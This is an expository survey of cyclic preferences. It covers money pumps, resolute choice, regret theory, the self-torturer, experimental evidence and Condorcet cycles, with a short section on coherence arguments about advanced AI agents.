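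In that tree she holds a ticket that will give her A, B or C, each with a chance of 1/3. The dean offers to go away if she pays him $20 (the sums are illustrative). If she refuses, he waits for the draw and then offers, for $40, to swap the contract she has won for the one she prefers to it: C for A, A for B, or B for C. If her preferences are strong enough that she would pay $40 for any of these swaps, she will accept whichever he offers. Refusing now therefore gives her an equal chance of each contract minus $40, while paying him gives her the same chances minus $20, so she pays. Both prospects are worse than keeping the ticket without paying anything, so self-regulation cannot steer her away from either.

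In the same tree, drawing lots is of limited help to someone with a cycle. When she is choosing between lotteries, there may be no other lottery she prefers to an even lottery over A, B and C. But after the draw she holds a single contract, and a trader can offer her one she likes better.

Dougherty's version of the money pump does not use backward induction. Jones owns one pint each of vanilla, strawberry and chocolate ice cream. She prefers a pint of strawberry to a pint of vanilla plus a small fee, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate, however much of each she already has. A seller will offer her three trades, whether or not she accepts the earlier ones: strawberry for vanilla and the fee, then chocolate for strawberry, then vanilla for chocolate. The table shows what she ends up with, depending on which of the later trades she makes.

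| Later trades she makes | If she accepts the first trade | If she refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 vanilla, 1 strawberry, 1 chocolate, minus the fee | 2 vanilla, 0 strawberry, 1 chocolate |
| Chocolate for strawberry only | 0 vanilla, 1 strawberry, 2 chocolate, minus the fee | 1 vanilla, 0 strawberry, 2 chocolate |
| Vanilla for chocolate only | 1 vanilla, 2 strawberry, 0 chocolate, minus the fee | 2 vanilla, 1 strawberry, 0 chocolate |
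| Neither | 0 vanilla, 2 strawberry, 1 chocolate, minus the fee | 1 vanilla, 1 strawberry, 1 chocolate |

In every row, accepting the first trade means giving up a pint of vanilla and the fee for a pint of strawberry, a swap she likes. So she accepts it whatever she expects to do later, and by the same reasoning she accepts the other two. She ends with one pint of each, as she began, but has paid the fee. She foresees this outcome, but it gives her no reason to refuse any single trade.

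Dougherty acknowledges that this version doesn't apply to someone whose preferences go in a circle over single pints but become transitive once she owns two or more, or to things she cannot have at the same time, such as three professorships. Dougherty also acknowledges that it assumes accepting one trade doesn't affect whether she accepts the next. If refusing the first trade would cause her to refuse the others, she is choosing between the top left and bottom right cells of the table, and she should refuse.

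### Keeping to a plan

That last possibility is close to what Edward McClennen called resolute choice. A resolute candidate facing the upfront pump decides at the start to refuse all three offers. When the dean offers her C at the end, she prefers it to A but keeps A because that was her plan.

This is arguably rational because the plan leaves her with A, which she prefers to the A− she would have ended up with otherwise. David Gauthier argued along these lines that she has a reason to follow a plan as long as following it is better than what she would have faced had she never adopted it. She can see at the start that her plan meets this condition, and it still does at the end.

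Gustafsson objects that the comparison with A− is irrelevant by the third offer, because the chooser can no longer end up with A−. She can have A or C, and all things considered she prefers C, so keeping A frustrates her preferences and gains her nothing. His objection relies on a principle he calls decision-tree separability, according to which the rationality of a choice depends only on what the chooser can still reach.

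Gustafsson thinks other explanations of how she sticks to the plan fail too. She might revise her preferences so that C no longer tempts her, but then she has escaped by giving up the cycle, which is what the money-pump argument recommends. She might bind herself to the plan in advance, but the original decision tree has no such option, and if we add one, the dean can pick a situation in which binding herself costs more than $20.

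Or she might care about her history, and prefer B to A− if A− comes with the knowledge that she could have had A for free. Gustafsson regards this as caring about a sunk cost. He also points out that without some limit on how finely we describe options, we could redescribe any choices as consistent. He concedes that his limit is a substantial claim about what people may rationally care about, which goes beyond purely formal decision theory.

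This concession matters because someone who rejects separability can accept every step of the backward induction without concluding that cycles are irrational. The decision trees do not show that a person is wrong to care about keeping to her plans. Gustafsson seems right that a person who acts only on her present preferences between contracts cannot defend refusing C. But we are judging methods by whether they avoid a sure loss, which his argument does not address. He says explicitly that it does not aim to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects. A resolute candidate avoids the loss if she can keep to her plan.

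In the upfront tree, she can keep A without paying only by refusing C at the third offer, but an agent that goes only by its current preferences among the remaining contracts will take C. So if an agent would still prefer each trade after paying a fee, it can have cyclic preferences and be safe from every trader only if it sometimes acts against a current preference, or if it remembers what it has turned down and lets that affect its choice.

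In 2013 Gustafsson tried to avoid questions of foresight and planning with an argument that involves no trading. Mr S. has to choose one of the three posts, and whichever he chooses, he prefers another. Levy replies that preferences between pairs don't settle what someone prefers when all three options are available. He borrows John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, staying at home to visiting Rome, and mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home when he could be climbing would seem cowardly. With all three available, Maurice can happily go to Rome. Levy thinks that even someone without a reason like Maurice's may treat the three-way choice differently, or settle it at random. This seems a fair answer to the claim that every choice must disappoint. But it also means that pairwise preferences no longer guide the choice, so the person needs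 another rule for choosing from three.

### Preferences too slight to pay for

A candidate could also escape if her preferences were so slight that any fee would outweigh them. She might prefer A to B but prefer B to A minus a single cent, so she would not trade B for any A− the dean offered.

Gustafsson answers that preferring A to B means preferring it by some margin, so there should be some amount she would pay, perhaps a minimal one. If the smallest unit of money is too large, the dean can instead charge her a small chance of losing one unit. He then risks nothing and sometimes gains, though her loss is no longer certain. In a footnote, Yudkowsky tells the reader to imagine a stronger preference, such as the wish not to have one's house burn down. That seems to concede the point for weak preferences, since it replaces them with different ones.

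The reply that the preferences are too slight to pay for works only if every preference in the cycle is that weak. In the upfront pump, the dean charges only for the preference for A over B, so the other two can be as weak as you like. A student with a five-gamble cycle like those in Tversky's gambles may care very little about the difference between neighbouring gambles, but e has an expected value 37 cents higher than a, so he might well pay a few cents to swap a for e. The self-torturer's cycle has the same structure. He takes a long series of barely noticeable steps towards an outcome he would pay a fortune to undo.

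A trader who charges a fixed fee can't exploit a cycle made up entirely of slight preferences, and such a cycle also does little harm. If someone would pay at most a hundredth of a cent for each step, a trader who takes her round a three-step cycle a thousand times gets at most 30 cents.

### Do people lose money this way?

Economists have run small money pumps in the laboratory, mostly on people who show preference reversals. A reversal occurs when someone chooses one gamble over another but puts a higher price on the one she rejected. Suppose she chooses a safe gamble over a risky one but values the safe gamble at $4 and the risky one at $6. An experimenter can sell her the risky gamble for $6, exchange it for the safe one, which she prefers, and buy the safe one back for $4, leaving her with no gamble and $2 less than she started with.

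People don't seem to keep losing money this way for long. *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings* (Chu and Chu, 1990) reported that reversals subside in such settings. In other auction experiments, people showed reversals in the first round, but by the fifth their bids generally agreed with their choices.

It is less clear what the participants learned. A person who loses money whenever she states a high price may just learn to state lower ones, without changing her preferences between the gambles. Reversals are also imperfect evidence about cycles, because people may approach naming a price differently from choosing. Gustafsson accepts that people do not let themselves be pumped continuously, but he does not think this threatens his argument. He says that people who escape by revising their preferences have learned the argument's lesson.

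Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, asked how much money a trader could in principle extract from ordinary shoppers. They inferred preferences from purchases. A household that buys one basket when it could have afforded another reveals that it finds the first at least as good, and strictly better if the other was cheaper.

Suppose that in one month apples cost $2 and oranges $1, and a household buys three apples and one orange for $7. The next month the prices swap, and it buys one apple and three oranges, again for $7. Each month it could have bought the other month's basket for $5. It has therefore revealed a preference for each basket over the other, which is a two-step cycle. A trader who knew this could buy each basket in the month when it costs $5 and sell it to the household in the month when it pays $7, for a total profit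 of $4.

Write x and x′ for the two baskets and p and p′ for the prices at which the household bought them. The trader's profit is

p·(x − x′) + p′·(x′ − x),

where p·x is the cost of basket x at prices p. The money pump index divides this profit by what the household spent, so here it is 4/14, or about 29%. For longer cycles the profit is the sum of the same kind of term at every step.

The data came from checkout scanners in four grocery stores in a large Midwestern city between June 1991 and June 1993. For 396 of the 494 households, food purchases formed at least one loop with a strict step. But the sums were small. The index was typically about 6% of food spending, or $12.80 on the average monthly food bill of $213. Poorer, older, less educated and smaller households had more severe violations.

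Echenique and colleagues also tested whether errors in the recorded prices could explain violations of this size, since the price on the shelf is not always the price at the till. They could not reject the hypothesis that the households were consistent, but they acknowledge that their test rejects too seldom, so this is weaker than positive evidence of consistency. A household whose tastes changed over the two years could also produce these figures without ever having cyclic preferences, much as Jim's adviser did by moving between buildings.

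The index can differ sharply from an older measure by the economist Sydney Afriat, which is based on how much of each budget we must ignore before the inconsistency disappears. Echenique and colleagues describe a loop of three purchases in which two of the rejected baskets cost as much as the chosen ones, while the third costs far less. Ignoring a tiny fraction of the budget removes the two ties and breaks the loop, so the shopper is almost perfectly consistent by Afriat's measure. But if the chosen basket at the third step costs $1 and the rejected one costs one cent, as in one choice of their numbers, the money pump index is over 80%. The results differ because Afriat's measure depends on the step with the smallest proportional gap in cost, while the money pump index depends on the total gap around the cycle.

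A positive sum does not always mean that the shopper has a cycle. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) distinguishes two notions of the money pump, which correspond to two notions of utility maximisation. The stricter notion assumes that a shopper values each basket at a fixed sum of money and maximises that value minus the basket's cost. If she chooses x at prices p, then u(x) − p·x is at least u(x′) − p·x′, and if she chooses x′ at prices p′, then u(x′) − p′·x′ is at least u(x) − p′·x. Adding the two inequalities cancels the utilities and shows that the trader's profit cannot be positive. A shopper whose valuations change with her income can fail this stricter test even though her preferences are transitive. Echenique and colleagues compute their index only where the purchases form a loop, so it does not count her as a violator.

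Nobody ran the pump, which is the main limitation of the paper as evidence of real losses. The paper describes the trader who buys the opposite baskets as fictional. The 6% measures how inconsistent the purchases were on a dollar scale, but it doesn't show that any household lost that money.

### Will AI agents lose their cycles?

Writers on AI safety have used money pumps to predict what advanced AI systems will be like. Yudkowsky's essay is the best-known example. In it, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, and then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she has lost 3 apples and gained nothing. No consistent rate of exchange between apples and oranges could explain her trades. Yudkowsky argues more generally that if an agent never throws away things it wants in this way, we can describe it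 as having consistent utilities.

He grants that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation, and that his examples are intuitive arguments rather than proofs. His claim about AI allows for a powerful system to have inconsistencies too subtle for humans to find. If we cannot catch the system going in circles, it looks to us like one with consistent utilities.

The essay does not say what would bring a system to this condition. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, makes the stronger claim that there is a push in this direction. The natural reason is that an agent has grounds to stop once it notices it is paying for nothing. She is replying to the AI researcher Rohin Shah, who had objected that any behaviour maximises some utility function. Even an agent that pays to go round in circles maximises a function that ranks histories full of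 circling above all others. Shah's point is correct, but agents that care about particular things, such as apples, and can run out of them could still face such a push.

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023) goes through the theorems that people usually cite and finds that none of them states that an agent must maximise expected utility or else be open to exploitation. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, shows that an agent maximises expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, but it doesn't involve exploitation. The complete class theorem does concern strategies that are worse than an available alternative, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

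Thornley doubts the completeness axiom. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and still has none when we add a dollar to the egg. It could swap the egg plus a dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and so lose a dollar. But its preferences don't require it to make the second swap. It can avoid the loss by following a policy Thornley proposes, which is never to choose an option it likes strictly less than one it has already turned down. He proves that an agent with foresight and transitive strict preferences can always follow this policy without acting against any preference. So an advanced agent could have incomplete preferences and not maximise expected utility, without losing anything as a result.

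In the upfront pump, the policy would save the money of an agent with cyclic preferences. After turning down A−, the agent must refuse B, which it likes less than A−, and then C, which it likes less than B, so it keeps A without paying. But refusing C goes against its preference for C over A. The proof had excluded this conflict by assuming that strict preferences are transitive. For an agent with cyclic preferences, the policy amounts to a form of resolute choice.

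The two sides are closer on cycles than the titles suggest. In the comments on Thornley's essay, a critic offered a short theorem. Suppose that for any two states of the world, an agent has a price it would pay to move from one to the other. If no series of moves that returns to its start yields a positive total payment, the agent cannot prefer to move from x to y, from y to z, and from z back to x, because those three moves would form such a series. Thornley accepted the theorem. His only objection was that it does not show what the coherence argument needs, since an agent without cycles may still have incomplete preferences and so not maximise expected utility. The critic replied that plain-English summaries of mathematics cannot state every assumption, and that the real gap in the argument is the assumption that an AI will have goals at all.

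The critic also pointed out that his own theorem assumes the agent's price depends only on where it is and where it might go, not on what it did before. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an agent that remembers its refusals. It gives good reason to expect that an agent without such a memory, and with traders around to exploit it, will either stop having cyclic preferences or lose money, but much less reason to expect this of an agent that keeps a record of its trades.

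Thornley also objects that a requirement of rationality does not predict how agents will behave. Gustafsson argues that rational agents have no cyclic preferences, and for that purpose he considers it irrelevant how likely they are to meet a trader like the dean. That likelihood matters for a forecast about AI. If nobody ever exploits a system's cycles, the threat of exploitation will not remove them, and something else in its training would have to.

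Developers could apply that pressure deliberately. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes measuring how far a language model's answers are from consistency and using the result as a penalty. For preferences, the measure relies on Afriat's theorem, part of the theory that Echenique and colleagues applied to grocery bills. The penalty is zero whenever some objective, no matter which, can account for the model's behaviour. Yudkowsky makes the same point about his three pizza toppings, which can be ranked without ties in six ways, any of which would avoid losing the penny.

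## Regret and the self-torturer: cycles defended as reasonable

If a person can give a good reason for every preference in her cycle, it is less clear that she has made a mistake, or which preference she should give up. Economists have defended cycles that arise from wanting to avoid regret, and philosophers have long argued about a man who accepts money for each imperceptible increase in pain.

### Choosing to avoid regret

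In 1982 the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed regret theory, in which a person compares what an act pays with what the rejected act would have paid. Suppose that three states of the world are equally likely, and that three acts pay these sums:

| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| C | 30 | 10 | 20 |

Act A yields 10 less than B in states 1 and 2 and 20 more in state 3. Similarly, B yields 10 less than C in two states and 20 more in the other, and so does C compared with A. If one difference of 20 matters more to her than two differences of 10, she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

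In general, let p_j be the probability of state j, and let x_j and y_j be what the two acts pay in it. She prefers the first act when

Σ p_j Ψ(x_j, y_j) > 0,

where Ψ changes sign when its two sums are swapped and increases with the first of them. The theory also assumes regret aversion, which means that a wide gap weighs more than the two narrower gaps that make it up:

Ψ(x, z) > Ψ(x, y) + Ψ(y, z) whenever x > y > z.

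If a gap of 10 weighs 1 and a gap of 20 weighs 4, the value of A against B is (4 − 1 − 1)/3 = 2/3. If a gap of 20 weighs only 2, the value is zero and she is indifferent. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1991) note in *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods* that replacing the inequality with an equality turns regret theory into expected utility theory, which doesn't allow preference cycles.

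The main objection is that each of the three acts gives a one-third chance of 10, of 20 and of 30. They differ only in which state brings which prize, so someone who cares only about money has no reason to prefer one act to another.

The reply is that she also cares about avoiding regret. David Bell pointed out in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (1982) that a person may accept less money to avoid the regret of learning later that another option would have turned out better. If she takes B and state 3 occurs, she gets 10 and knows that A would have paid 30. If she takes A, she never gets more than 10 less than B would have paid. So A protects her from the worst regret in that choice, and wanting this protection doesn't seem foolish.

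This reply works only if she will find out what the rejected act would have paid. It also raises doubt about whether she has a cycle. When she chooses between A and B, B may leave her with 10 and the knowledge that she missed 30. When she chooses between B and C, the worst B can bring is 10 and the knowledge that she missed 20. If we count regret as part of the outcome, B is a different option in each choice, so her three preferences relate six options and don't form a loop.

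Redescribing the options in this way eliminates the cycle, but Baumann (2022) objects in *Rational Intransitive Preferences* that transitivity then no longer applies, because preferences with no options in common can neither satisfy nor violate it. Regret theory itself keeps the plain descriptions and allows the cycle.

A related difficulty arises if the prizes themselves form a cycle. Suppose she prefers prize a to b, b to c, and c to a. One act gives her a, b and c in three equally likely states, and another gives her b, c and a in the same states. The first act gives her the prize she prefers in every state, so by the usual principle of dominance she should take it, even though both acts offer the same chances of the same prizes. Baumann grants that someone who accepts cycles has to modify the principle, but does not say how.

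The regret-averse person has an easier choice when A, B and C are all available. The best payment in every state is 30, and each act falls short of it by 0 in one state, 10 in another and 20 in the third. If she compares each act with the best she could have had, all three are equally good and she can take any of them. *An axiomatic foundation for regret theory* (Sugden, 1993) gives axioms for choices between two acts, and these axioms resemble the standard ones without transitivity. It extends them to larger menus by making the preference between any two acts depend on the menu.

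### Fishburn's general theory

The decision theorist Peter Fishburn developed a more general account, skew-symmetric bilinear utility. It gives each pair of prizes a number φ(x, y) that obeys the same sign rule as v. For two lotteries p and q, it takes the average of φ over all combinations of prizes:

φ(p, q) = Σ Σ p(x) q(y) φ(x, y).

The person prefers p to q when the result is positive. "Bilinear" means the result is linear in each lottery's probabilities. Expected utility is the special case φ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y).

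This theory avoids the objection about equal chances. Swapping a lottery with itself changes nothing, so φ(p, p) = −φ(p, p), and φ(p, p) must be zero. Acts A, B and C are all the same lottery, so she is indifferent between them.

But lotteries with different prizes can form a cycle. *Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2018) describes a fund manager who wants to hold whichever portfolio earns more. Portfolio A pays $4m with probability 2/3 and otherwise $1m. Portfolio B pays $3m for certain. Portfolio C pays $5m with probability 1/3 and otherwise $2m.

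A beats B, and B beats C, each with probability 2/3. C beats A when C yields $5m, or when C yields $2m and A yields $1m, so the probability that C beats A is 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/3) = 5/9. The manager therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. This is Fishburn's theory with φ = 1 for a higher prize and −1 for a lower one, so the size of the difference between prizes doesn't matter. The mathematicians Hugo Steinhaus and Stanisław Trybuła first described such cycles in 1959.

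The manager has a clear purpose, and each preference serves it. She would be hard to call irrational if her bonus depended on beating one rival portfolio. She can also tolerate the cycle by choosing a portfolio at random, since some lottery over the portfolios is unbeaten.

### Do people choose this way?

Economists first looked for evidence of regret theory in preference reversals, the conflicts between people's choices and their prices. Critics then showed that the usual method of eliciting prices could produce reversals even in people with transitive preferences. Loomes and colleagues therefore asked only for choices between pairs. In one of their ten triples, the payment depended on a numbered ticket:

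| Act | Tickets 1–30 | Tickets 31–60 | Tickets 61–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £18 | £0 | £0 |
| B | £8 | £8 | £0 |
| C | £4 | £4 | £4 |

Regret theory allows someone to prefer B to A, C to B, and A to C. Suppose the gaps between payoffs have these invented weights: 10 for £18 and £4, 8 for £8 and £0, 7 for £18 and £8, 4 for £4 and £0, and 2 for £8 and £4. These weights satisfy regret aversion. B then beats A by 0.3 × 8 − 0.3 × 7 = 0.3, C beats B by 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.4, and A beats C by 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 4 = 0.2.

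The theory rules out the opposite cycle, A over B over C over A. On tickets 1–30, A's lead over B and B's lead over C support that cycle, but A's lead over C counts against it and outweighs them combined. On tickets 31–60, B's lead over A counts against the cycle and outweighs the other two leads combined. On the remaining tickets, C's leads over A and B cancel out. The three comparisons therefore add up to a negative total, so they cannot all favour the cycle.

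The experiment had 200 participants, who each answered 20 questions, including all three pairs from five triples. They could look ahead and revise their answers, and a die then picked one question to play for real money. Cycles made up between 14% and 29% of the response patterns, depending on the triple. The predicted cycle was more common than its opposite in all ten triples, and the difference was significant in seven. Ninety-eight participants had cycles only in the predicted direction, 19 had them only in the opposite direction, 11 had them in both, and 72 had no cycles.

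Loomes and colleagues argued that random error should produce both cycles equally often, so they took the imbalance as evidence of regret. But random error produces them equally often only under special conditions. In the triple above, 42 of 100 people ranked C over B over A, and only six ranked A over B over C. An error in the choice between A and C turns the first ranking into the predicted cycle and the second into the opposite one, so random error alone would produce the predicted cycle more often.

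Across all ten triples, the answers were transitive but one slip away from the predicted cycle in 577 cases, and one slip away from the opposite cycle in 219. Actual cycles were more lopsided, with 169 in the predicted direction and 35 in the other, so slips may not fully explain the difference. But each question appeared only once, so we can't estimate how often people slipped.

The layout of the questions may also have affected people's choices. In the choice between A and B, the experimenters showed B's £8 in two separate columns. Sugden and Chris Starmer later found that splitting an outcome this way can change choices. If a prize looks more attractive in two columns than in one, the same act can appeal more in one question than in another, and the resulting choices can look like a cycle caused by regret.

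Birnbaum and Schmidt (2009), in *Testing transitivity in choice under risk*, repeated their questions to estimate error rates. One set of options was a 50% chance of $100, a 90% chance of $50, and $37 for certain. They gave the questions to 127 students in two sessions about 20 minutes apart, and to 162 people online. Each session presented every choice twice, with the order of the options swapped.

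In the first session, one student gave the same cycle twice, and another twice gave the cycle in the opposite direction, while 25 students twice ranked the $50 gamble first, $37 second and the $100 gamble third. The other sets and the online group gave similar results. The data were compatible with everyone having transitive preferences.

This is weaker evidence against regret theory than it seems. Birnbaum and Schmidt designed the lotteries to test two other theories, which predict the cycle in the direction that regret theory rules out. The experimenters also described each lottery only by its probabilities, so participants could not see which prize they would miss in each state.

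Butler and Pogrebna instead modelled their lotteries on the fund manager's cycle, without telling people to pick the likely winner. Each lottery had three equally likely prizes. In their most successful triple, X paid £15, £15 or £3, Y paid £10 whatever happened, and Z paid £27, £5 or £5. People chose between the lotteries in all three pairs twice, and their choices formed a cycle in 59% of cases the first time and 60% the second. About a quarter of participants gave the same cycle both times. In the other ten triples, the rate of cycles ranged from 4% to 35%.

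Changing moods don't easily explain a cycle rate of 60%. Someone who drew one of three rankings at random, separately for each question, like Jim's adviser on random days, would cycle in one direction with probability 8/27 and in the other with probability 1/27, for a total of one third. Butler and Pogrebna add that standard models of error around a fixed ranking cannot produce a rate above 25%.

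In most of these cycles, people preferred Y to X, Z to Y, and X to Z. This is the opposite direction from the fund manager's cycle, and the direction that regret theory allows. The experiment was designed around a preference for the likely winner, but that preference apparently didn't guide most of the choices.

Later work by Michael Birnbaum suggests the result is less robust. He analysed the same data with the true-and-error method and found significant evidence of cycles in four of the eleven triples. After correcting for errors, the average rate of cycles across all eleven was about 18%. In 2023 he reported giving those four triples to 22 people, who faced each choice 60 times. One person chose like the fund manager, and six others had cycles at least part of the time. But among 220 students given the same four triples, he estimated that only about 3% of preference patterns were cyclic.

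Nobody has explained this large gap. In the study with 22 people, several developed cycles only after many sessions, while the students had just two short blocks of questions. But both prizes in each of the students' choices depended on the same draw from an urn, which should have made regret easy to imagine. So regret, or something like it, probably gives a few people cyclic preferences, but the experiments do not support it as a general account of how people choose.

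### The self-torturer

In 1990, the philosopher Warren Quinn published the best-known case of a seemingly reasonable preference cycle. In Edward's retelling in *Transitivity of preferences and well-known counterexamples*, a man wears a medical device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each day he can stay where he is or move up one setting and receive £10,000. He cannot feel any difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers to take the money and move up. At setting 1,000 he has £10 million and is in terrible pain, and he would rather be back at 0 with nothing.

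The self-torturer prefers setting 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000 over 999, but he prefers 0 to 1,000. Baumann gives a similar version of the coffee example, in which the drinker earns one cent for each extra grain of sugar. She prefers each cup to the one before, but she won't drink 10,000 grains of sugar for $100. A small payment can turn a loop of indifference into a cycle of strict preferences.

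Quinn's own answer was that the man should choose a stopping point in advance and keep to it. He might compare only settings 0, 100, 200 and so on, which feel clearly different, and decide that 200 with £2 million is best. When he gets there, he will still prefer 201 to 200, but he should refuse it. This is a form of resolute choice that lets him keep his cyclic preferences. Gustafsson's objection to resolute choice seems less persuasive here, because if the man accepts 201 for being better than 200, he will have the same reason to accept 202, and so on up to settings he knows are worse than 200.

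Others deny that every step is an improvement. Suppose the self-torturer would give up more than £10 million to avoid the pain of setting 1,000. If the total harm is the sum of the harms of the steps, at least one step must do more than £10,000 worth of harm. His mistake is to treat a harm he cannot notice as no harm. If he corrected it, he would prefer to stop at some step, and the cycle would disappear.

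At least one step changes how the self-torturer feels, even if he cannot say which. If every setting felt exactly like the next, setting 0 would feel exactly like setting 1,000, which it does not. A defender of the cycle can reply that pain is what a person feels, so a step he cannot feel adds none. But this reply assumes that two pains are exactly the same whenever he cannot tell them apart.

This argument shows that the steps are not all harmless, but not that any one of them does him harm that outweighs £10,000. That conclusion needs the further assumption that the harms add up, which he may reject. Perhaps he cares only about pain he can tell apart from what he felt before. In that case his preferences do form a cycle, and he still needs a way to choose.

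Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman offer a solution that needs no fixed stopping point. They argue that the man has a vague goal, such as living a life without serious pain. No single step makes the difference between achieving that goal and failing, just as no single cigarette ruins a smoker's health. He can keep his step-by-step preferences without always having to act on them. He may take the money at any given step, but he must not take it so often that he ends up in serious pain. Unlike Quinn's answer, theirs does not explain why he should stop at 200 if he would still be fine at 201. But a man who stops anywhere in a broad middle range has achieved both his aims, making money and avoiding serious pain, and it isn't clear that he needs to justify the exact setting.

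### Can "better than" go in a circle?

The self-torturer's cycle concerns what one man prefers. The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin argue that "better than" itself can fail to be transitive. If they are right, someone with cyclic preferences may be responding correctly to how good the options are.

Some defenses of preference cycles use spectrum arguments, which go back to Derek Parfit. One example starts with three days of severe torture. The next state is very slightly milder pain that lasts twice as long, which seems worse. Each later step also makes the pain a little milder and doubles its length. After twenty steps, the pain lasts more than 8,600 years but is only that of a hangnail. Each state in the series seems worse than the one before, yet many people think the hangnail is better than the torture.

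John Broome replies that "better than" is transitive because of what it means. He compares it to other expressions of the form "more F than". If x is heavier than y and y is heavier than z, then x must be heavier than z, and the same holds for "better" because it means having more goodness. He can conclude that one of the judgments in the series is false, even if we cannot tell which, so the options do not really form a cycle.

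Temkin thinks that different considerations may matter in different comparisons. Length decides which of two similar pains is worse, but only intensity counts when torture is compared with a hangnail. On that view, a state has no fixed amount of goodness, so Broome's comparison of goodness with weight fails. But Baumann notes that critics could then object that the cycle is trivial, because Temkin has changed the rules from one comparison to the next.

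Another way to save transitivity is to deny that every pair in the series has a definite ranking, an option Toby Handfield and Włodek Rabinowicz have explored. Somewhere between torture and a hangnail, a slightly milder pain that lasts twice as long may be neither better nor worse than the pain before it. The chain then has a gap, and the remaining judgments are consistent.

This seems easier to accept than either alternative, because exact exchange rates between intensity and duration are hard to believe in anyway. Baumann shares this doubt and sees it as a reason not to rest the case for cycles on spectrum arguments.

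### Baumann's lunch

Baumann's own argument needs only three options. Fred can have a slice of pizza for $2, spaghetti for $4, or saltimbocca, a veal dish, for $6. He likes the dearer dishes better. A difference of $2 hardly matters to him, but a difference of $4 does. Baumann illustrates this with the following numbers:

| Comparison | Taste | Price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaghetti over pizza | 0.3 | −0.001 | 0.299 |
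| Saltimbocca over spaghetti | 0.3 | −0.001 | 0.299 |
| Pizza over saltimbocca | −0.6 | 0.799 | 0.199 |

Every total is positive, so Fred has a cycle. His preferences fit Tversky's additive difference model. Baumann contrasts him with Kurt, who judges fruit only by taste but prefers a banana to an apple, an apple to a peach, and a peach to a banana. Baumann considers Kurt irrational. But he thinks a cycle can be rational when someone judges by two or more criteria and differences on at least one of them do not count in proportion to their size.

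The weak point is how Fred values money. If saving $4 matters to him, it is presumably because of what $4 can buy, and two savings of $2 buy the same things. Ignoring each $2 then looks more like a convenient habit than something he has reason to do. Money can matter unevenly, as in Baumann's example of someone who urgently needs £15 for a train ticket, but an ordinary utility function can represent that case by giving a high value to having £15. A cycle requires that differences matter unevenly in themselves, whatever the person ends up with. Regret is a better candidate for this than lunch prices, because it is a response to the difference between what someone got and what she could have had.

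Baumann answers such doubts by arguing that options have no value on their own and that people can judge them only against each other. This does not settle the matter, because standard theory also derives its utilities from comparisons between pairs, and the dispute is about whether those comparisons should be consistent with each other.

He also considers an argument by the economist Gordon Tullock, who suggested asking a person with a cycle which of the three options she prefers. If she names A, she contradicts her claim to prefer C to A. Baumann answers that people's preferences among three options always rest on their preferences between two. According to Veit, Paul Anand answers the charge of inconsistency by saying that preferences may change when options are added or removed, which is closer to Levy's point about Maurice. Anand's reply seems stronger because it leaves room for a reasoned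 choice among three options.

Baumann thinks cycles can be rational only among options that are all good or all bad. A good option is better than a neutral one, and a neutral option is better than a bad one. If one of each formed a cycle, the bad option would be better than the good one, which he thinks is unacceptable. The self-torturer's cycle may break this rule, if the early settings with their payments are good for him and the last ones are bad.

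Baumann says that when all of Fred's options form a cycle, he should just pick one, because he has a reason to eat lunch but no reason to eat any particular lunch. This is the simplest form of tolerance, and it seems adequate when all the options are acceptable. It would be bad advice for the self-torturer, who might pick setting 900.

Edward describes another case with several criteria, from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, who imagines choosing between three apartments:

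| Apartment | Size | View | Commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 m² | Garden | 5 minutes |
| B | 70 m² | Skyline, lake and woods | 60 minutes |
| C | 100 m² | Brick wall | 30 minutes |

She prefers B to A for its size and view, C to B for its size and commute, and A to C for its commute and view. Each time, the apartment she prefers is better on two of the three criteria. Three flatmates who each cared about only one criterion, a different one for each, would produce the same cycle by majority vote.

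## Majorities that prefer A to B, B to C and C to A

The flatmates' problem is more than two hundred years old. In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a group can have a preference cycle even though none of its members has one. Three voters are enough:

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

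Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each majority is a different pair of voters, and no voter holds all three preferences.

These rankings are perfectly symmetrical, so they give no reason to choose one option over another. A less even group of 20 voters is more useful for comparing methods:

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
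| 6 | A | B | C |
| 6 | B | C | A |
| 5 | C | A | B |
| 3 | C | B | A |

To compare two options, we add up the groups that rank one above the other.

| Pair | Prefer the first | Prefer the second | Majority margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 6 + 5 = 11 | 6 + 3 = 9 | 2 |
| B against C | 6 + 6 = 12 | 5 + 3 = 8 | 4 |
| C against A | 6 + 5 + 3 = 14 | 6 | 8 |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so no option beats every other by majority, which means there is no Condorcet winner. But the three margins differ, and voting rules can use them to pick a winner.

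In a three-option cycle, the smallest of the three majorities is at most two thirds. The triangle inequality applies to voters as it does to moods, so the shares of voters who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A add up to at most 2.

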